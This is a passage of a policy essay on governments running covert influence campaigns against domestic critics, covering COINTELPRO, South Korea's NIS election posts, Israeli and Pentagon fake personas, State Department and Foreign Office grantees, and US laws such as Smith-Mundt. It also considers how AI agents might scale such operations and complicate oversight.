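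The First Amendment protected most of what the targets were saying. In 1969 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* that the government could not punish even advocacy of lawbreaking unless the speaker meant to incite imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. The Bureau continued its operations for two more years. About 18% of all approved proposals were aimed directly at speaking, teaching, writing or meeting.

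The Bureau had told a few outsiders about some of its operations. Hoover wrote to the attorney general in 1958 about a programme to disrupt the Communist Party, and the briefing papers he prepared for a House subcommittee mentioned anonymous mailings and "psychological warfare". The Church Committee found no record that any of these officials asked to know more. It also found no support for the Bureau's claim that anyone outside had heard of the Socialist Workers Party, Black Nationalist or New Left programmes. Outsiders therefore heard only about the operations against communists and the Klan, which were the easiest to defend.

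In 1971 burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and the Bureau closed COINTELPRO that April "for security reasons". A Justice Department committee later concluded that many of the program's actions exceeded the Bureau's authority, though Attorney General William Saxbe described most of them as legitimate. After the Senate inquiry that followed, Congress created permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies.

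### An order from the top in South Korea

Won Sei-hoon ran South Korea's National Intelligence Service from 2009 to 2013. The service had a psychological operations unit, and it defended the unit's online work as a response to North Korean propaganda. Before the presidential election of December 2012, Won's subordinates posted about 110,000 messages on bulletin boards, Twitter and other sites. Many depicted opponents of the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye, as North Korean sympathisers, as Yoo reported in *Former South Korean Spy Chief Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*.

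The service's internal inquiry found that it had also used as many as 30 teams of outsiders over two years, including civilians who were skilled at using the internet, according to Snopes' *South Korean Agency Confirms Efforts to Sway 2012 Election* (2017). Park won narrowly, and nobody knows how many votes the posts changed. A count of teams and posts isn't enough to support Snopes' description of the effort as successful.

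South Korean law already forbade this, and the courts eventually enforced it. The first court found that Won had broken the law governing the service but had not intended to influence the election, and it gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years. In 2015 the Seoul High Court rejected that distinction and sentenced him to three years in prison. It ruled that the service had interfered in the public's decision-making and neglected its legal duty of political impartiality, The Korea Herald reported. A later hearing raised the term to four years, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea’s former spy chief jailed for election meddling* (2017). The Supreme Court upheld this in April 2018, and 11 of 13 justices agreed that Won had violated both the intelligence law and the election law, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling*.

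The first two rulings came while Park was president, so judges were willing to act against an operation that had helped the incumbent. The service gave its account of its outside teams only in 2017, after Moon Jae-in, the candidate it had worked against, took office. The final judgment came more than five years after the vote, longer than a South Korean presidential term. The penalties may deter the next director, but they came too late to protect voters in the 2012 election.

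Won was also convicted in a separate case that covered other political meddling, losses of public money and bribery. The appeal court in that case sentenced him to seven years in prison. The judges said many employees had been unable to refuse his illegal orders and had ended up with criminal convictions, according to Asia Economy's *'Political Manipulation' Won Se-hoon Sentenced to 7 Years in Appeal Trial*. A retrial increased the sentence to nine years, as Kim reported in *'Political Manipulation' Won Se-hoon Sentenced to 9 Years Imprisonment*. One official who had told psychological operations staff to post comments for the ruling party received 18 months, according to Asia Economy's *Former NIS Comment Chief Yuseongok Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*. With AI agents, a director would need to give such an order to far fewer people, so fewer could refuse it, report it or testify about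 it.

In December 2020 the National Assembly rewrote the law governing the service, removing domestic security intelligence from its duties and transferring its investigations of pro-North Korean activity to the police from 2024. The old law had already required impartiality, so narrowing the service's duties was probably more useful than adding another ban.

### Fake citizens in the Gaza war of 2021

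In May 2021, the Israeli army ran a covert campaign that was aimed at Israelis from the start and did not attack the opposition. According to The New Arab's *Israel army waged 'propaganda campaign' on own citizens in 2021 Gaza bombings*, the army's Spokesperson's Unit concluded several days into the bombardment of Gaza that Palestinian rockets were having a greater psychological effect on Israelis than the army's own strikes. The unit then used accounts posing as ordinary Israelis to post pictures of the strikes with the hashtag #GazaRegrets. In one caption, it complained that "they" showed only Israel under attack and said everyone should see how strong the country was.

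+972 Magazine's *Inside the Israeli army's propaganda wing* reports that soldiers also used the accounts to interact with supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu and other right-wing politicians. They aimed to firm up support and don't seem to have singled out any critic. But they were still posing as members of the public in a domestic political argument, with Israelis who opposed the bombing on the other side.

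After the newspaper Haaretz exposed the campaign, the army admitted to using "a limited number" of fake accounts for one day and called it a mistake, according to iNFOnews. A news report archived by News Sniffer puts the number at dozens and calls the operation illegal. Illegality is less firmly established here than in South Korea, where a court ruled on it. The fake accounts got few likes or shares. The army had also given real influencers images and hashtags to spread.

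The Times of Israel's *IDF admits psychological warfare attempt targeting Israeli citizens* notes that the unit handles both the army's domestic and international media campaigns. Its staff therefore had no boundary to cross between foreign and domestic work. They were addressing their everyday audience and changed only the name on the account. A foreign-link test would help little in such an office, but a rule that every post must carry the army's name would have covered the whole campaign.

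The army said it had not used the tactic since the 2021 war, but its earlier admission evidently did not stop the unit from hiding its authorship. From October 2023 to December 2024, the same unit ran WhatsApp, YouTube and Instagram channels that it presented as an independent non-profit fact-checking service. A soldier who worked on the videos said the channels were for foreign audiences, and their description was in English. But the unit also recruited Israeli influencers to spread the material, and some of their followers were presumably Israeli. The material reached millions of viewers.

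### American personas aimed abroad

*Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, analysed Pentagon-linked accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in the summer of 2022. The accounts had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The Twitter data covered 146 accounts and 299,566 tweets over almost ten years, and included both an openly American messaging campaign and covert ones. The Meta data covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The covert accounts used computer-generated faces and posed as local people or independent news outlets. Many posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a strong sign of automation.

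The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared a connection to the US military, but more time or money may have gone into them, so their following doesn't prove that openness attracts readers. These figures do suggest that the Pentagon gained very little from the covert personas relative to the risk of exposure. Two videos from sham news outlets got hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, though one of them was an apolitical item about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

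Who ordered the network is not fully public. Twitter named the United States and Britain as the network's presumptive countries of origin, Meta named the United States, and neither named an agency. The Pentagon began a review of its psychological operations that September, but its spokesman would neither confirm nor deny that the military had run the accounts (Malay Mail, 2022).

The second case is better documented, and it began as counter-influence work. In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan, and Chinese operatives spread a related theory through fake accounts. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed Washington to fight back. A Reuters investigation, republished in full in Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China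 during pandemic* (2024), reports that military staff and contractors in Tampa, Florida, then ran at least 300 accounts on X that impersonated Filipinos. The accounts attacked Chinese masks, test kits and above all the Sinovac vaccine, which was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year. In Central Asia and the Middle East, US Central Command spread the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and so were forbidden to Muslims.

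Within months, a campaign that began as a reply to a false story about the origin of a virus was trying to frighten people away from a vaccine that the World Health Organization would later approve. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer told Reuters. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. Filipinos also had other reasons to be wary of vaccines, including an earlier scare over a dengue vaccine.

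The military had authority for much of this. In 2019 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat and let commanders bypass the State Department. Congress had explicitly authorised clandestine influence operations outside war zones that year. At least six senior diplomats objected to the campaign and were overruled.

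The campaign was slow to end. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that it had easily spotted the accounts, and the Pentagon promised to stop its messaging about Covid but did not. The National Security Council ordered a halt to anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, yet some went out in April, and other deceptive posts about the pandemic continued into the summer. In 2024 the Pentagon told Manila that it had made "some missteps", according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). A spokesman acknowledged that the Pentagon had distributed content about Sinovac's safety, but said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters quoted. He declined to say whether contractors had handled them.

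The Pentagon has since rescinded parts of Esper's order. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the target country, and the policy restricts messages aimed at broad populations. The widening went beyond vaccines, since the Pentagon's internal review also found political and social messaging "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. Reviewers also criticized the main contractor for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from, which shows that internal reviewers can treat poor concealment as the fault to correct.

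### Did either campaign reach Americans?

US law prohibits the military from directing propaganda at Americans, and Reuters found no evidence that the vaccine campaign did so. But the posts were public, and more than a million people in the United States speak Tagalog at home, so some of them could easily have seen a Tagalog warning about the vaccine even if the campaign wasn't aimed at them. Doubts can also spread without the original post. Interaksyon cites research showing that people who distrust one vaccine often become unsure about others.

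Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory mapped followers of the 2022 network's covert Twitter accounts and found clusters centred on Iran (45.4% of the map), Arabic-speaking countries (20.6%) and Afghanistan (10.6%), but no American cluster. The map shows only 13,946 closely connected accounts out of the 60,798 that followed at least one covert persona, and a fifth of the mapped accounts could not be placed. Some Americans probably followed the personas, but the tweets averaged half a like each, so it is hard to believe that they had a large effect on American opinion.

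Content from the Pentagon's later news-style websites also seems to have reached few Americans so far. One of them, Entorno Diario, posted in Spanish for Latin America and ran an English mirror that any American could read. DiResta counted 2,426 views for 135 English tweets, against tens of millions for the Spanish account. This low reach protected Americans more than any rule did. An AI agent that writes fluently in every language and replies to anyone in a thread would weaken that protection.

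### How much a few exposed cases can prove

These cases show that a democracy can do this, even when the law bans it. They can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because misuse can affect whether a programme becomes known. If there were 200 covert persona programmes and 20 were turned on domestic critics, the true rate of misuse would be 10%. Angry citizens and journalists might expose ten of those 20, while only nine of the other 180 became known. Misuse would then appear to occur in about half of all programmes. But if officials hid misuse more carefully, the public might learn of only one of the 20 abusive programmes and 36 of the others, and conclude from one abuse in 37 programmes that the problem is rare. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

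Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory noted that, with few exceptions, studies of online influence operations had focused on authoritarian governments such as those of Russia, China and Iran. Because democracies' programmes have had less scrutiny, the shortage of known cases is weak evidence that democracies behave well.

In a passage reproduced by Alpha History, the Church Committee described a "consistent pattern" in which programmes that began with limited goals had expanded. The committee had set out to investigate abuses, so its sample was not representative. COINTELPRO is somewhat better evidence, because the committee examined all five of its programmes, including the one that kept to its targets. The other four widened. But the five shared an agency, a director and a decade of political panic, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent cases would be.

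Investigators may expose a covert programme without finding all of it. When the Church Committee asked the FBI whether it had taken any similar actions after closing COINTELPRO, the Bureau first replied that a review had found none. It later disclosed two, and the committee discovered a third. The order closing the programme had allowed exceptions, which agents would file under individual cases, and the Bureau had more than 500,000 case files.

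## Counter-disinformation work by grantees and contractors

Governments give much of their work against foreign propaganda to outside organizations. A grantee receives public money to pursue an agreed aim, while a contractor sells the government a service. In both cases, an official usually describes the foreign threat, and the organization decides post by post whom to answer. If the people running its accounts think domestic critics are helping the foreign power, they can attack those critics without a government order. South Korea's election posts, by contrast, needed a spy chief's instructions. Nobody has shown that an official ordered the attacks described in this section.

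### The Iran Disinformation Project

In September 2018 the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office then leading American work against foreign propaganda, awarded funding to the E-Collaborative for Civic Education (ECCE). Mariam Memarsadeghi, who favoured a hard line on Iran, had founded the group with her husband. According to The Intercept's *State Department Cut Funding for Controversial “Iran Disinfo” Project*, the award was worth $1.5 million, and ECCE had received nearly $10 million from the US government over about a decade.

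ECCE had sent the State Department two proposals. One, for $1.4 million, would encourage Iranians to organise for personal freedoms, better jobs and a cleaner environment. The other, for $500,000, would counter the Iranian government's disinformation. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Global Engagement Center Federal Assistance Award Management and Monitoring* (2020) found that officials had combined the title, purpose and budget of the first proposal with the objectives of the second. ECCE pointed out the mistake a month after the award, but nobody corrected it.

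The project publicly promised to expose Tehran's "nefarious influence". Its Twitter account, @IranDisinfo, posted in English, Farsi and sometimes Arabic, and had just over 2,700 followers, according to The Times of Israel's *US suspends funding for Twitter account on Iran that trolled critics*. It attacked Iran's leaders and also people in the United States who disagreed with President Trump's Iran policy. It called Negar Mortazavi, a journalist in Washington, "Devil's Advocate". Mortazavi cannot return to Iran because she has worked for the US-funded Voice of America. The account also attacked Jason Rezaian, a Washington Post journalist whom Iran had detained for a year and a half, for criticising Trump's visa ban.

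Another target was Tara Sepehrifar, a researcher at Human Rights Watch. In April 2019 she asked on Twitter for information about companies that could not sell medicine to Iran because of US sanctions. The account called her a supporter of the regime's "so-called Moderates" and accused her of working to prove the claims of Iran's foreign minister. In *I Funded My Own Twitter Troll With Taxpayer Dollars* (The Nation, 2019), she recalls dismissing the tweet as ordinary trolling. She writes that the project attacked dozens of people, including journalists at Radio Farda, another US-funded broadcaster. She also describes sexual insults from anonymous accounts but does not claim to know who ran them.

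Mortazavi looked into the new account and found that the Global Engagement Center was funding it. A congressional staff member also told the center about the tweets. On 30 May 2019 an official telephoned ECCE to say it should address foreign audiences and stay out of online debates with American organisations. Memarsadeghi promised to bring the account's operators back within the project's scope. The department suspended the funding the next day. An official said "the bulk" of the account's work was acceptable but that some recent tweets fell outside the project's scope.

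Lea Gabrielle, the head of the center, told a House subcommittee in July that the center had never intended "to have anyone tweeting at US citizens" (Buncombe, 2019, *Trump administration says it has terminated support for controversial anti-Iran campaign*). The internal emails that The Intercept quotes are consistent with this, since they show officials trying to restrain the account, though only after complaints arrived.

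### The Integrity Initiative

The Institute for Statecraft was a Scottish charity whose main project, the Integrity Initiative, brought experts together to counter Russian disinformation. The UK Foreign Office gave the project £296,500 in 2017–18 and £1,961,000 the following year, according to The Ferret.

In December 2018 the Sunday Mail reported that the Initiative's Twitter account had shared articles attacking Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the Labour opposition. One article called him a "useful idiot" who had "helped the Kremlin cause", and another linked his communications chief to the Kremlin's agenda (Civil Society News, *Foreign Office probes charity it funds for ‘anti-Corbyn’ bias*, 2018).

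The evidence on whether the account favoured one party is mixed. The account also shared an article urging Conservative peers to "come clean about Russia links", according to PoliticsHome's *Minister launches probe after government-backed charity shared posts critical of Jeremy Corbyn*. Christopher Donnelly, the institute's co-founder, told The Courier that about 400 of some 26,000 tweets mentioned a party or politician, split roughly equally between the main parties. That is the institute's own count, and an equal split could still include more criticism of one side. Donnelly apologised to Corbyn and said the institute should not have sent the tweets, because neither the Foreign Office nor Scottish charity law allowed party political comment.

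Sir Alan Duncan, the responsible minister, first said he would "totally condemn" any such activity. Two days later he told the House of Commons that reports of Foreign Office money supporting party politics in Britain were "wholly untrue". In the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Institute for Statecraft* (2018), he argued that the grant covered work abroad and did not pay for managing the account, and that the contract barred the institute from using the money to influence Parliament, the government or political parties.

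Emily Thornberry, Labour's foreign affairs spokeswoman, replied that the institute's funding applications had made Twitter an integral part of the work. That year's budget included £275,000 to increase media coverage and expand the impact of the website and Twitter account. Duncan's denial may still be narrowly accurate, but money for overseas work frees a charity's other income for everything else. The Foreign Office had provided about half of the institute's income in the year to November 2017, and its funding for the Initiative then rose more than sixfold.

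The affair became public after hackers claiming to belong to Anonymous published the institute's funding proposals and minutes, which Russian state media then publicised. The Foreign Office knew of the hack by 23 November, but Duncan said he learned of the matter from the Sunday papers more than two weeks later. He suspected Russia, though investigators could not yet attribute the hack with certainty, and he told MPs that Russian disinformation had fooled some of the institute's accusers. In effect, he accused the opposition of helping Russia because it had asked about tweets that accused its leader of helping Russia. His answer was poor because the tweets had been public all along and the hackers' motives have no bearing on whether the institute sent them.

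### The campaign against two USA Today journalists

In February 2012 USA Today published articles about poorly tracked Pentagon spending on propaganda in Iraq and Afghanistan. Someone then created fake Twitter and Facebook accounts in the names of the reporter, Tom Vanden Brook, and his editor, Ray Locker. Websites, a Wikipedia entry and dozens of message-board posts also appeared, and their timing followed the paper's reporting, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit Notes* (2012). Some of the fake material accused the two men of having Taliban backing, according to a report archived by News Sniffer.

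In April a Pentagon official told USA Today that all the contractors denied involvement in the campaign against its journalists, according to Poynter's *Pentagon contractor admits to propaganda campaign against USA Today journalists*. The next month Camille Chidiac, who owned 49% of Leonie Industries, admitted responsibility. Leonie had received about $120 million in Pentagon contracts since 2009. Chidiac had stepped down as its president in 2008 but still represented it at conferences. The company said that he had used none of its money and that it had known nothing about the campaign, according to Arizona Public Radio's *Co-Owner Of Pentagon Propaganda Contractor Admits Attacking Journalists* (2012).

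Nothing indicates that public money paid for these attacks, so the case does not show a government programme straying from its purpose. It matters because people who make their living from influence contracts may know how to damage a reputation, and they have a financial reason to do this to journalists who question the contracts. It also shows how little a funder learns by asking a contractor. If Leonie did not know what its co-owner was doing, its denial was honest but told the Pentagon nothing useful.

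### How critics come to look like foreign helpers

The attackers in these cases associated their targets with the Iranian government, the Kremlin or the Taliban. This association is useful to a grantee because it makes an attack on a critic look like the work the government is paying for. Sepehrifar's research might have supported something Iran's foreign minister had said, and the account treated it as work on the minister's behalf. By that standard, agreeing with a foreign government is enough to count as a foreign link.

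The Integrity Initiative may have spread criticism of Corbyn less deliberately. In the debate recorded by Hansard (2018), Duncan said the account did "some automatic retweeting of stories that relate to Russia", which he offered as proof of neutrality. But British articles that mention both Russia and a British politician often accuse the politician of being soft on Moscow, so an account that retweets by topic will spread many such accusations even if its operators aren't targeting any party.

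People working for @IranDisinfo attacked dozens of critics over several months. A contractor's AI agent that targeted claims instead of accounts could attack every researcher, journalist and aid worker who questioned the sanctions. It would also keep going where a human operator might have stopped after noticing that the target was a former prisoner of Iran.

Written instructions have an advantage over an operator's private opinions because an official can read them before the agent starts work and see that they would cover Sepehrifar. The contractor may object to this, since the instructions are part of what it sells. An official without technical knowledge may also approve an instruction that looks reasonable without testing whom it selects.

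The Global Engagement Center was already paying for early work on such systems when it funded ECCE. The objectives of another award from fiscal year 2018 included "message generation capabilities" and "intelligent counter messaging systems", according to the State Department Office of Inspector General.

### Reports reach the funder, posts often do not

The center made 39 awards that year, worth $58.6 million, and the auditors examined ten of them in detail. The files listed one official as the representative responsible for monitoring all ten, but he told the auditors he handled only administrative tasks. Four of the ten recipients submitted performance reports that listed activities without connecting them to any measure of progress. Five recipients said nobody at the center had ever asked about their reports. None of the files contained the written assessment of those reports that department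 policy required.

Understaffing explains some of this. A hiring freeze had lasted until May 2018, and one grants officer had to oversee 38 of the 39 awards. Background checks were slow too. Six months after ECCE's award began, Memarsadeghi wrote to the department that she and several key staff still had no confirmation that they had been cleared.

The audit was similarly limited. The auditors compared each award's stated purpose with the center's legal mandate and found that 38 of the 39 matched. ECCE's did not, but only because officials had copied the purpose from the wrong proposal. The auditors did not assess whether the tweets about American critics fell outside the project's scope, so the project that attacked Sepehrifar and Rezaian would have passed if officials had copied the right purpose.

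Contractors also acted as intermediaries between the center's officials and its grantees. In August 2019, 60 of the 105 people working there were contractors, not counting one whom the government employed directly. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Assistance Report* (2022) examined five agreements relating to Iran. Four of them let contractors approve the grantees' work plans, a decision that federal policy reserves for government employees. In two instances, a contractor asked grantees to produce messages on sensitive Iranian themes. The official responsible for those grants learned of the request nine weeks later and said the messages contradicted department guidance.

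The center disputed part of this account and said that a team director, a government employee, was fully aware of the messaging. It could not produce records of its inquiry into the contractor because staff had conducted it by telephone. The State Department Office of Inspector General withheld the grantees' names, and nothing published links these requests to the attacks on critics in 2019. The requests do show that a government can lose track of who directs its messages and who writes them. The inspector general later recorded that the center had checked all active awards for the problem, as recommended.

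In the Commons, Thornberry asked whether Foreign Office officials had monitored the Initiative's tweets. Duncan cited the terms of the contract in reply, which did not answer the question. Monitoring would have taken little staff time. At ten seconds each, one person could read 26,000 tweets in about 72 hours, and a search for party leaders' names would have found the worst ones in minutes.

An AI agent might post 26,000 messages in a day, which an official would need about nine working days to read. The funder would depend even more on summaries, which the contractor's own software might write. Mortazavi made up for the funder's inattention by tracing a single named account. That would be much harder if the agent used personas.

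Agents could also leave better records than human staff do. Software can store every instruction, draft and post, which few small charities would manage, and officials could search the archive for the names of journalists and opposition politicians. But the contractor will normally run the system and hold the archive, so officials will have only the access the agency negotiated. If the contract requires only quarterly reports, the agency will probably get nothing more.

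### Who bears the penalty

The State Department formally ended ECCE's agreement on 17 July 2019 and backdated the termination to 31 May. Gabrielle had told Congress a week earlier that the center had already terminated it. About $1.2 million of the budget remained unspent. The Intercept reports no penalty for any official.

ECCE kept some of its ties to the department. In June an official at the US embassy in Berlin and Memarsadeghi discussed whether Tavaana, ECCE's civic education platform, could spread the ambassador's messages in Farsi. A colleague who had reviewed Tavaana's posts raised no objection and noted that the link between Tavaana and @IranDisinfo was not widely known. Around the same time, ECCE was discussing a new grant that the department had invited it to apply for. In November another official thanked Memarsadeghi for Tavaana's coverage of protests in Iran and offered to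 forward videos.

One defence of this is that Tavaana was a separate project and officials had found nothing improper in its posts. But it had the same leader and project manager, and the official who supported the collaboration seems to have seen the public's ignorance as an advantage. One of the Intercept reporters on the story had been a target of @IranDisinfo, so the article's tone should be treated with some caution, but its main evidence is the department's own emails. The department later told The Intercept that the center had ended its work with ECCE in 2019 and that the department no longer funded any of the group's programmes.

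Scotland's charity regulator, OSCR, opened an inquiry the day after the Commons debate. It found that the institute did not meet the legal test for a charity and that its trustees had breached their duty of care. The Integrity Initiative did not provide the public benefit that charity law requires, and the trustees had failed to oversee the Twitter account effectively. The regulator also criticised some trustees' salaries and the institute's poor records. It took no formal action because the institute had made changes, including ending its involvement in the Initiative. Two trustees agreed to resign.

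These findings are serious but concern the charity, because the Scottish regulator enforces charity law. Its inquiry could not settle what Foreign Office officials had known or should have checked. The Foreign Office had concluded that the tweets showed "no systemic bias", according to Civil Society News' *Russian state hacked charity, says Foreign Office* (2018). After the regulator published its findings, a Foreign Office spokesperson said the department expects charities receiving its grants to comply with charity law.

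The US Army suspended Chidiac, but not Leonie, from government contracting, Federal News Network reported. He had promised to sell his stake in Leonie but still held it that December, according to a company spokesman quoted by Boing Boing (2012). A lawsuit against him alleged that he had boasted the newspaper "would never know it was him".

Each of these penalties is defensible. A company should not necessarily lose its contracts because of one owner's private malice, and a charity that reforms may deserve to survive. But officials who choose a partisan grantee and never look at its posts can expect the grantee to take the blame, so they have little reason to choose or monitor the next one more carefully.

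If a contractor used an AI agent, responsibility would be harder to assign, because the company that built the underlying model would also be involved. The agency could blame the contractor for the agent's instructions, the contractor could blame the model for misreading them, and the model's developer could reply that its terms of use forbade the whole project.

Cancelling the contract would also achieve less if an agent, rather than people, wrote the posts. When a government stops paying a group like ECCE, the group may no longer be able to pay its writers. An agent costs much less to keep running, and the contractor may still have the software, the personas and the profiles of critics it compiled, which it could offer to another agency or a political party. A contract can require the contractor to surrender or delete this material, but the agency has to insist on that before it signs.

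## Legal bans on domestic propaganda and who can enforce them

A contract protects only the parties who sign it, so a critic attacked by a contractor's AI agent needs protection from a law. Congress has passed four main restrictions on domestic government propaganda, which cover different agencies. None mentions AI, and The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* finds that the United States has no comprehensive legal framework for networks of AI-run personas. The older laws still apply to AI agents because they restrict how and for what purpose an agency may use its money, whether a person or a program writes the message.

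| Law | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What decides a breach | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Mundt rules, as amended (22 U.S.C. 1461-1a) | The State Department and the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM) | Using their funds to influence public opinion in the United States | Purpose; American exposure alone is no breach | The agencies' own lawyers, and Congress through the budget |
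| Defense spending ban (10 U.S.C. 2241a) | The Defense Department | Spending on publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States without specific authority | Purpose, and probably where the effect is meant to occur | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Congress |
| Yearly "publicity or propaganda" ban | Agencies that the spending acts fund | Unauthorised propaganda, including material that hides its official source | What the material is and whether it names its source | The GAO and Congress |
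| Covert action rule (50 U.S.C. 3093) | Any agency that takes covert action | Covert action meant to influence US politics, opinion, policies or media | Intent | The president and the congressional intelligence committees |

No citizen appears in the last column. None of these laws expressly gives the people whom propaganda reaches a right to sue over it.

### What Smith-Mundt did and did not ban

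The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 mainly authorised the secretary of state to spread information about the United States abroad, through the press, radio, films and information centres. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy*, written in 2012, explains that the original text contained no express ban on distribution at home. It provided only that members of Congress and the American press could examine the material, in English, at the State Department. Many people nonetheless believe that the act barred all government propaganda aimed at Americans from 1948 until Congress lifted the ban in 2013.

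Officials seem to have treated that clause as a limit anyway. By 1967 a federal advisory commission was recommending that Congress allow domestic distribution, according to The Fulcrum's *Congress Bill Spotlight*, which dates the ban to 1948. Congress wrote an explicit ban only in 1972, when it added that the material "shall not be disseminated within the United States". In 1985 Congress passed an amendment, named after Senator Edward Zorinsky, that repeated the ban and barred the US Information Agency, which then ran most of this work, from using its funds "to influence public opinion in the United States". A 1990 change let the National Archives release material 12 years after its first use abroad.

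The Smith-Mundt rules covered only public diplomacy and international broadcasting, although the Congressional Research Service notes that other agencies, including the Defense Department, considered themselves bound by them. During COINTELPRO, the FBI sent out newsletters in the name of a fictitious socialist committee. This did not violate the Smith-Mundt Act, because the act did not apply to the FBI and the programme had ended a year before Congress added the ban on domestic propaganda.

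The ban on distribution also restricted a good deal of harmless material. It prevented a Minneapolis radio station from replaying a Voice of America broadcast in Somali for the city's large Somali community. After the Haitian earthquake, it slowed an offer by Sirius satellite radio to carry emergency broadcasts in Creole. Once the agencies began publishing online, they could hardly comply.

The Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2012, which became law in January 2013 as part of a defense bill, dropped the ban on distribution but kept the ban on influencing American opinion, so aiming this material at Americans remained illegal. The current U.S. Code lets the State Department and USAGM use any medium even if Americans see the result, which makes ordinary spill-over lawful. The section applies to those two bodies "and to no other department or agency of the Federal Government".

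Guidance from USAGM (2019) shows how an agency can turn a legal ban on domestic propaganda into a working rule. USAGM staff may publish material online for people overseas even if people in the United States might also see it. They may not try to build an American audience, for example by syndicating programmes through domestic media. A counter-influence agent could follow a rule like this fairly easily when it publishes posts, but less easily when it replies to someone, because a reply is directed at a particular reader.

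Opponents of the 2012 change argued that material written to persuade foreigners will also persuade the Americans who see it. They expected officials to gradually shift towards persuading Americans, since domestic opinion matters far more to an administration's survival. Supporters answered that Americans would be able to read what their government said abroad on their behalf, and that Congress could oversee it better. Supporters have the better argument for signed material, because journalists and voters need to see it to check it. Their argument doesn't apply to unsigned material, which Americans may read without learning anything about their government.

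The narrow coverage also creates a problem when agencies share work. The Smith-Mundt Act lets the State Department delegate work to other agencies and transfer some of its funds to them, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the restrictions might then apply unevenly. This was a technical point in 2012, but it became more pressing in March 2026, when the Rubio cable directed embassies to coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations units. If an embassy chooses the target and a military unit writes the reply, lawyers can argue that the Smith-Mundt rule doesn't apply, even though readers would see the same message either way.

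### The military, the yearly ban and covert action

The Defense Department has had its own permanent ban since 2009. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes* is a single sentence that bars the department from spending money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless a law specifically authorises it. It does not define propaganda or say what has to happen within the United States. If "within the United States" referred to where people work, the law would have banned the anti-vaccine personas that military staff and contractors ran from Tampa. The more natural reading is that the Pentagon must not pursue a propaganda purpose at home. On that reading, the campaign would not become unlawful because Americans came across its Tagalog posts by accident.

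Congress has also repeated a ban on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" in its annual spending acts. This ban covers much more of the government than either permanent ban. The comptroller general, who heads the GAO, has interpreted it to include material that hides its source, is purely partisan or glorifies the agency. Agencies that broke the ban also violated the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids them to spend money that Congress has not provided.

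The yearly ban on covert propaganda is probably the most useful of the four laws against AI personas. A purely partisan purpose is difficult to prove, and officials can always cite national security. Concealment is easier to establish because it depends on whether the account disclosed the government's role. But GAO decisions on covert propaganda normally come after an agency has spent the money, and the ban lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it in the spending acts.

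The covert action rule is stricter on paper. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* prohibits any covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. The president must sign a written finding that names every agency taking a significant part and states whether any outside party will do so. The finding may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or of a statute. The intelligence committees normally receive it before the action begins, though in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit access to eight congressional leaders and any others the president includes.

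The definition of covert action covers secret efforts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, but it has broad exceptions for traditional diplomatic and military activities, traditional counterintelligence and traditional law enforcement. A military persona programme can therefore fall outside the rule if its lawyers classify it as a traditional military activity. The classification also affects who in Congress learns about the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that Congress wrote these definitions partly to settle which committees oversee which operations.

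The word "abroad" creates another gap. A secret campaign aimed solely at Americans would not meet the definition of a covert action, because it would not be an effort to influence conditions abroad. The ban on influencing American opinion would therefore not literally apply to it. A presidential finding under this law still could not authorise such a campaign, and the spending bans and the First Amendment would still apply. But the duty to report covert actions to the committees, which is the part of the law most likely to get the campaign noticed, would not.

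Even a programme that qualifies could change its targets without triggering a new report. The president must notify the committees of a significant change or a significant new undertaking, and judges whether an undertaking is significant by considering six factors, including the risk of death, the cost, the need for wider authority and the likely damage to diplomatic relations. The factors do not include whether the operation has started to reach Americans. Switching an agent from answering particular accounts to answering particular claims costs almost nothing and endangers nobody's life, so officials could decide in good faith that they had nothing to report.

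### The bills to restore the old ban

The murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 revived Smith-Mundt as a political issue. The Fulcrum reports that two days later, a TikTok video called for Congress to restore the ban in Kirk's name, and President Trump reposted it. Within a week, Senator Mike Lee introduced S. 2844, the *Charlie Kirk Act* (2025).

The bill would ban domestic distribution and domestic influence only by USAGM and its broadcasters, although the press release from the Office of Senator Mike Lee said it would "block the federal government from propagandizing its own citizens". It would also loosen one restriction on the State Department. The current section forbids both the department and USAGM to influence American opinion, but the new version names only USAGM. The department might not gain much freedom, because a separate 1998 provision, which the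 Congressional Research Service describes, also stops it from using its public diplomacy money for this purpose. The omission may be a drafting accident, but a bill against government propaganda should not relax the rules for the department that sent the March 2026 cable.

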